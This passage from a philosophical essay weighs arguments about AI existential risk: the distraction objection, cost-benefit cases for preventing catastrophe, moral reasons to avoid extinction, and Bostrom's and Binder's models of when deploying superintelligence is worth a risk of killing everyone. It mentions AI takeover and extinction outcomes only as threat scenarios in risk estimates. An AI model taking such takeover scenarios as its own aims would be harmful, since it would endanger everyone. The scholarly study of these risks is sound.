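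In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the argument about institutions in steps. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, lets companies frame the discussion around the future, and turns legislators' attention to future systems. The second premise is that these effects distract from the harms AI causes now. For each alleged effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

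Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. Executives are prominent in the debate, but industries such as tobacco and energy have long influenced policy too, and they usually played down the dangers of their products instead of advertising them. Swoboda and colleagues also find little evidence that AI companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. Google, for example, took an image generator offline in 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, which suggests that present failures worry companies too. Policymakers also continued to address present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, and President Biden's executive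 order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

Swoboda and colleagues judge the distraction argument largely unsupported, but they do not reject it entirely. They accept that companies could distract people by talking only about abstract future systems and playing down current harms. They also accept that some priorities compete. Someone worried about bias might want to spend money on cleaning the data that a model learns from, while someone worried about extinction might think this would achieve little. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development. This is worth knowing but is no reason to dismiss the argument.)

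Swoboda and colleagues' examples show that governments have not ignored present harms. The critics' claim can still be true, because it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a government raises its spending on algorithmic bias from 10 million to 12 million pounds, but would have raised it to 15 million if ministers had heard less about extinction. Spending has grown, but it is 3 million pounds lower than it would have been. Swoboda and colleagues also point out that internet searches for AI ethics held steady or grew, and that organisations working on it continued to receive funding. This evidence has the same limitation. To measure distraction in budgets, researchers would need to compare similar governments or funders that differed in how much they heard about existential risk.

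Some spending that reduces existential risk also serves the ordinary interests of living people. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy had given $99 million to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, according to Cremer and Kemp. A laboratory that detects new viruses early would help against both an engineered plague that might kill everyone and an ordinary epidemic.

### Ordinary disasters as risk factors

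Ord doesn't have to call ordinary disasters existential to count them, because he can treat them as risk factors that make an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to deal with. According to Cremer and Kemp, he thinks this justifies spending some resources on large catastrophes, but he gives priority to risks that could destroy humanity's potential directly.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen extend the idea to present-day AI. One example is the power of technology companies over governments. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make Facebook and Google pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. The parties later reached an agreement. If companies can resist regulation in this way, governments may find it harder to control more dangerous technology later. That would make an ordinary political problem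 relevant to existential risk and give the people who work on each a reason to cooperate.

Cremer and Kemp think that separating direct risks from risk factors requires knowledge nobody has. They argue that a risk seems direct when someone can tell a fairly complete story about how it would kill everyone. This favours speculative dangers, where there is little evidence to contradict the story, over closely studied ones such as climate change. Ord calls the case for existential risk from AI more speculative than the case for any other major risk in his book, yet he ranks that risk highest.

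Cremer and Kemp illustrate how misleading the distinction can be with a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The spraying might never directly cause a global catastrophe. But if a nuclear war or a large volcanic eruption stopped it for a long time, the warming it had been masking would arrive rapidly, while people were already struggling to cope. Cremer and Kemp would ask how much a process adds to the overall chance of extinction, given how vulnerable the world is at the time. Crary makes a related objection to Ord's argument that environmental damage is more likely to contribute to extinction indirectly, through political instability. She doesn't see why that should make the damage less urgent.

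Ord could accept most of this. If a risk factor raises the chance of an existential catastrophe by more than some direct risk does, working on the risk factor has the higher expected value, other things being equal. Giving priority to direct risks would require evidence that they add more to the total risk or are easier to reduce.

Even with better estimates, the original objection would remain. Suppose a pandemic would kill 50 million people and raise the chance of an existential catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. On Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, that increase is an expected loss of 10¹³ lives, 200,000 times the number of people the pandemic would kill. Nearly all the reason to prevent the pandemic would then come from its effect on the future rather than from the 50 million deaths.

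The same applies to Cremer and Kemp's alternative if people use no other measure, because it also ranks disasters by how much they add to the chance of extinction. A famine that killed a million people in an isolated country and left the rest of the world undisturbed would barely count as a risk factor, so the case for preventing it would have to rest on the harm to the people who starved.

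## Reasons to prevent extinction that need no posthuman future

The harm to living people is reason enough to prevent a famine, and it may also be reason enough to prevent a catastrophe that would cause extinction by killing everyone. If so, someone could support heavy government spending to prevent engineered plagues and nuclear war without comparing the present to a posthuman civilisation, or even caring whether anyone is born in the future.

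### What staying alive is worth to people now

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make this case with cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already use to decide on road safety and pollution rules. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI as causes.

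They take their risk figures mainly from Ord, who estimates a 10 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years, a 3 per cent chance of one from an engineered pandemic, and a 5 per cent chance of a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83 per cent, which leaves a risk of 17 per cent a century, or about 1.85 per cent a decade. The world will have fewer than nine billion people, so at least five in nine would die in such a catastrophe. An average American therefore has roughly a 1 per cent chance of dying this way within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

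Shulman and Thornley then list measures the United States could take, such as developing prototype vaccines, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, taking missiles off hair-trigger alert and funding AI safety research. They expect the measures together to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

To put a price on this, they use the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation's main figure is $11.8 million, and $7 million is the bottom of its range. The calculation goes as follows:

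1. Lowering the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and loses 7 per cent of its value each year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The package is therefore worth well over its cost. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and their share alone is worth $517 billion.

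The package breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. If the starting risk is smaller than Ord estimates, the package would have to remove a larger share of it to be worth $400 billion. The table shows these shares. The last column uses the $11.8 million figure and a discount rate of 3 per cent.

| Chance of a global catastrophe this decade | Share to remove, cautious figures | Share to remove, less cautious figures |
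|---|---|---|
| 1.85% (all three causes) | 3% | 1% |
| 0.8% (leaving out AI) | 8% | 3% |
| 0.185% (a tenth of the first figure) | 33% | 13% |
| 0.0185% (a hundredth of it) | Not worth it | Not worth it |

So the argument doesn't depend on AI being dangerous, and it might still hold if the total were ten times too high, but not a hundred times. The assumed reduction is harder to check. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine an enormous set of worlds that fit our evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They think the true reduction is nearer 0.5 percentage points. This is a judgement, and someone who thinks treaties and vaccine programmes barely affect such risks can reject it.

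The case for the pandemic measures is firmer because it doesn't require estimating the chance of anything unprecedented. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so the yearly chance is around 1 per cent. Lowering that chance to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, more than Shulman and Thornley expect the measures to cost.

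They also treat Ord's figures for existential catastrophe, which measure the risk of losing humanity's potential, as figures for mass death. His 10 per cent for AI includes outcomes that people would survive, such as a permanent takeover with little killing. If such outcomes made up half of that 10 per cent, the risk per decade would fall from 1.85 to about 1.3 per cent, which is still high enough for their conclusion.

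Because the calculation counts only deaths, extinction differs from other mass deaths only in scale. The death of all nine billion people would be less than twice as bad as the death of five billion, and a peaceful end to childbearing would not count as bad at all. Counting only deaths also changes which dangers take priority. Ord thinks a full-scale nuclear war is fifty times as likely this century as a nuclear war that destroys humanity's potential, so preventing nuclear war matters more for saving living people than for protecting the long-term future.

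Shulman and Thornley care about that future, but they argue that a policy guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one based on the overwhelming importance of future generations. The second policy might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, and voters would not accept it. They argue that it would also reduce risk only slightly further, because the best measures would already be funded and each additional measure has less risk left to remove. In their example, a dangerous pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1 per cent. Halving one of these chances removes half a percentage point of risk, and then halving the other removes only a quarter of a point.

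Refuges that would help a few survivors rebuild are an exception, since they do little for most people now alive. For refuges, Shulman and Thornley would count what citizens are willing to pay for their moral commitments, so future generations would carry weight to the extent that living people care about them. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

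### Moral reasons without astronomical numbers

Finneron-Burns observes that many philosophers assume extinction would be bad and go straight to ways of avoiding it. In 2017 she examined four reasons why causing it might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, bring pain or death to existing people, and traumatise them. She judged these by contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Objections must come from individuals with something at stake, so she accepts only the last two reasons. Someone who never exists has no complaint, and the loss of civilisation does not in itself harm anybody.

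On this view, a plague that killed everyone and a permanent tyranny would both be terribly wrong. Keeping today's technology for ever would not wrong anyone merely because the future contained fewer or less advanced people. Someone with an incurable disease might still object to a ban on medical research, but they would be objecting to dying early.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object that both Finneron-Burns and the philosopher Johann Frick assume that merely possible people cannot be harmed by never existing. Parfit offered one way to resist this assumption. He thought that being created could be good for someone even though it was not *better* for them than never existing. If that gives possible people some claim on us, their number matters again, though how much depends on how weak their claims are compared with those of living people who would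 lose their lives.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks our own lives give us a reason to care about later generations. He imagines that you will live a normal lifespan, but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after your death. He also imagines a world where nobody can have children and the last people die at a normal age. Neither event would shorten your life, yet Scheffler thinks many of us would lose confidence that much of what we do is worth doing. A researcher looking for a cancer treatment that might take fifty years would have an obvious reason to stop. He thinks activities without such a goal would also seem less worthwhile, because we see ourselves as taking part in traditions that will outlast us.

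Scheffler's argument implies that universal infertility would be a disaster even if it were painless. It requires that people come after us, but not that they be numerous or more capable than we are. Work that depends on continued technical progress would lose some of its point in the fair society that stays at today's technology, but teaching, music, family life and most scholarship would not. The argument applies less strongly to extinction in the distant future, because most of us know that the Earth will one day become uninhabitable and carry on as before.

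Frick instead argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is worth preserving for its own sake. We can want tigers to survive without wanting as many tigers as possible, and we can want humanity to continue without thinking that a trillion people are better than a billion. On this view, extinction is a loss even if everyone chose it, and its badness doesn't grow with the number of planets we might have settled. The fair society preserves what is valuable about humanity, but that value might be lost if a virus destroyed everyone's ability to reason, because Frick thinks it has much to do with capacities such as thought, art and moral understanding.

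The implications of Frick's reason for successors are less clear. Someone could welcome machines with those capacities if they value humanity for the capacities, but not if they value this particular species. Final value also does not by itself justify every sacrifice. For example, people preserve cathedrals for their own sake but would not let a city starve to save one.

Many of our ancestors gave up their comfort, and sometimes their lives, for the good of posterity. Kaczmarek and Beard argued in 2020 that if we drove ourselves extinct, even by a unanimous decision, we would wrong those ancestors by making their sacrifices less worthwhile. By their argument, a voluntary extinction that Finneron-Burns could permit would be wrong. The argument applies to a natural disaster only if we could have prevented it and failed to.

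The debt has limits, though. A woman who went hungry so that her children could eat achieved what she wanted when they grew up healthy, and her sacrifice doesn't obviously oblige her great-grandchildren to have children. The argument works best for people who sacrificed themselves for something open-ended, such as lasting freedom or a nation's survival. A permanent tyranny might betray many of them, but the fair society would probably disappoint only those who had worked for endless technical advance.

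A religious account can also start from a standard other than future well-being. In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, Riedener (2021) begins with Bostrom's definition, including its clause about lost potential, then focuses on humanity destroying itself without passing into some successor. In the published version, *Human extinction from a Thomist perspective*, Riedener (2022) suggests that followers of Thomas Aquinas should see this as a complete failure at what God made humanity for, as extreme hubris, and as a loss.

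The first two considerations apply to what we do, so an asteroid that nobody could stop would involve neither failure nor hubris. They also give no obvious reason to condemn stagnation, since Aquinas thought people could fulfil their nature with thirteenth-century technology. A Thomist might worry that remaking human nature is also hubris, although that would need a separate argument.

The table applies these accounts to four cases. The answers for tyranny and stagnation are mostly inferences from what each account says about extinction.

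| Reason for concern | A weapon kills everyone | Everyone freely stops having children | A permanent world tyranny | The fair society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in a cost-benefit analysis | Yes | No | Only for the deaths it causes | No |
| Harm to existing people (Finneron-Burns) | Yes | No, if it harms nobody against their will | Yes | No, unless it withholds what people need |
| Our need for successors (Scheffler) | Yes | Yes, though those who choose it may not mind | Partly, if it destroys our traditions | Mostly no |
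| Humanity's final value (Frick) | Yes | Yes | Only if it destroys what makes humanity valuable | No |
| Debts to the past (Kaczmarek and Beard) | Yes | Yes | Probably | Mostly no |
| Our God-given nature (Riedener) | Yes | Probably | Unclear | No |

A related reason to prevent extinction counts more strongly against stagnation. In 1978 the philosopher Jonathan Bennett felt that humanity's adventure was worth continuing and that we might have important business to finish, though he considered this a personal preference, not a principle. That business might include a complete science, which a society whose instruments never improved might never finish. It might also include ending war and injustice, some of which the fair society has already done.

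### When living people want the future sooner

The verdicts on stagnation depend on what people ordinarily want, and one of the most common wishes is not to die. Bostrom took this into account in 2002, when he allowed that a posthuman transition eighty years away could count as a major existential risk for people who hoped to live to see it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026), a recent working paper, examines what everyone now alive would lose from such a delay.

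He compares launching a superintelligence with risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability of failure *x*, launching raises life expectancy if

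(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. Much depends on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The next model lets people wait while researchers make the system safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before a launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), p₀ the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and r the rate at which safety work reduces that chance. Expected years of life for a launch after t years are

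E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × 1/m₁.

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of being alive at the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years. The table gives the wait that makes the sum of the two terms largest.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
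|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

For existing people, long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. If safety improves very fast, a long wait is unnecessary, and if it hardly improves, waiting achieves little. *Astronomical Waste* argues that a total utilitarian would wait ten million years to gain one percentage point of safety, but existing people can't wait that long.

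Bostrom then considers people who value each year 3 per cent less than the one before. Centuries of extra life count for much less to them, and the 97 per cent limit falls to about 44 per cent. He also considers people who are somewhat averse to risk and would find life after the launch twice as good. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, they should wait 8.4 years and then launch, with about a one in five chance of killing everyone.

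He expects safety work to speed up once researchers can study a finished system. He therefore suggests moving quickly until such a system exists, then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving priority to the worst off usually favours an earlier launch.

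The model exaggerates the harm of short delays because it uses a constant death rate of 1/40, which means that 2.5 per cent of people die each year. But Bostrom also says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year. The rates differ because most deaths come late in life, while the model spreads them evenly. With a death rate of 0.8 per cent, someone facing a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year should wait nearly eleven years instead of eight months. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the exact numbers, but this difference changes the practical advice.

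Under his assumptions, however, if the fair society's founders could safely have had 1,400 years of healthy life and instead get 40, each of them would lose most of a lifetime to stagnation. That loss doesn't depend on counting anyone unborn. A person who lived 1,400 years would also meet part of Bostrom's old description of a posthuman. Living people could therefore want a posthuman future for themselves, although this argument depends on how likely the extra centuries are and how much people want them.

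Shulman and Thornley also start from present interests, but they count only lives saved from catastrophe. They mention cures for diseases among the benefits that very cautious regulation might deny people. Both approaches can support funding safety research, which makes a successful launch more likely. They may differ on slowing AI down, because each year of delay would mean more deaths from ageing if the technology would cure it.

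In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls Bostrom's paper an argument for AI accelerationism, a position Haggstrom finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, and his worry is that AI will kill him before he turns 65. Accelerationism is a fair label for some of the model's results, since Bostrom finds that in several scenarios developers should reach the technology sooner than they otherwise would. The label fits less well with the pause Bostrom recommends afterwards, and he says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

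In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objects that counting healthy years leaves out other things people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replies that he would not endorse evaluating outcomes this way all things considered, but that it may form part of a more plausible view. He had considered love for children and grandchildren, and thinks love for ageing parents may roughly offset it. This addresses when people would want the benefits to arrive, but not their wish for humanity to continue, which he leaves for an analysis of existential risk that he may never write.

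Another reader imagines earlier generations reasoning in the same way. They would have staked everything on tenuous hopes of immortality, such as alchemy, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. The comparison is a little unfair, because a gamble is worth taking under the model only if its chance of success is high enough, and alchemy had none. But it does show that the model leaves out the people who would have come later. A generation that considers only its own years of life will accept risks to humanity that Scheffler or Frick would give it reason to refuse.

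*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) similarly finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk. Better safety techniques might then fail to reduce existential risk, because a gamble that such actors had considered too dangerous may become attractive to them once it is a little safer.
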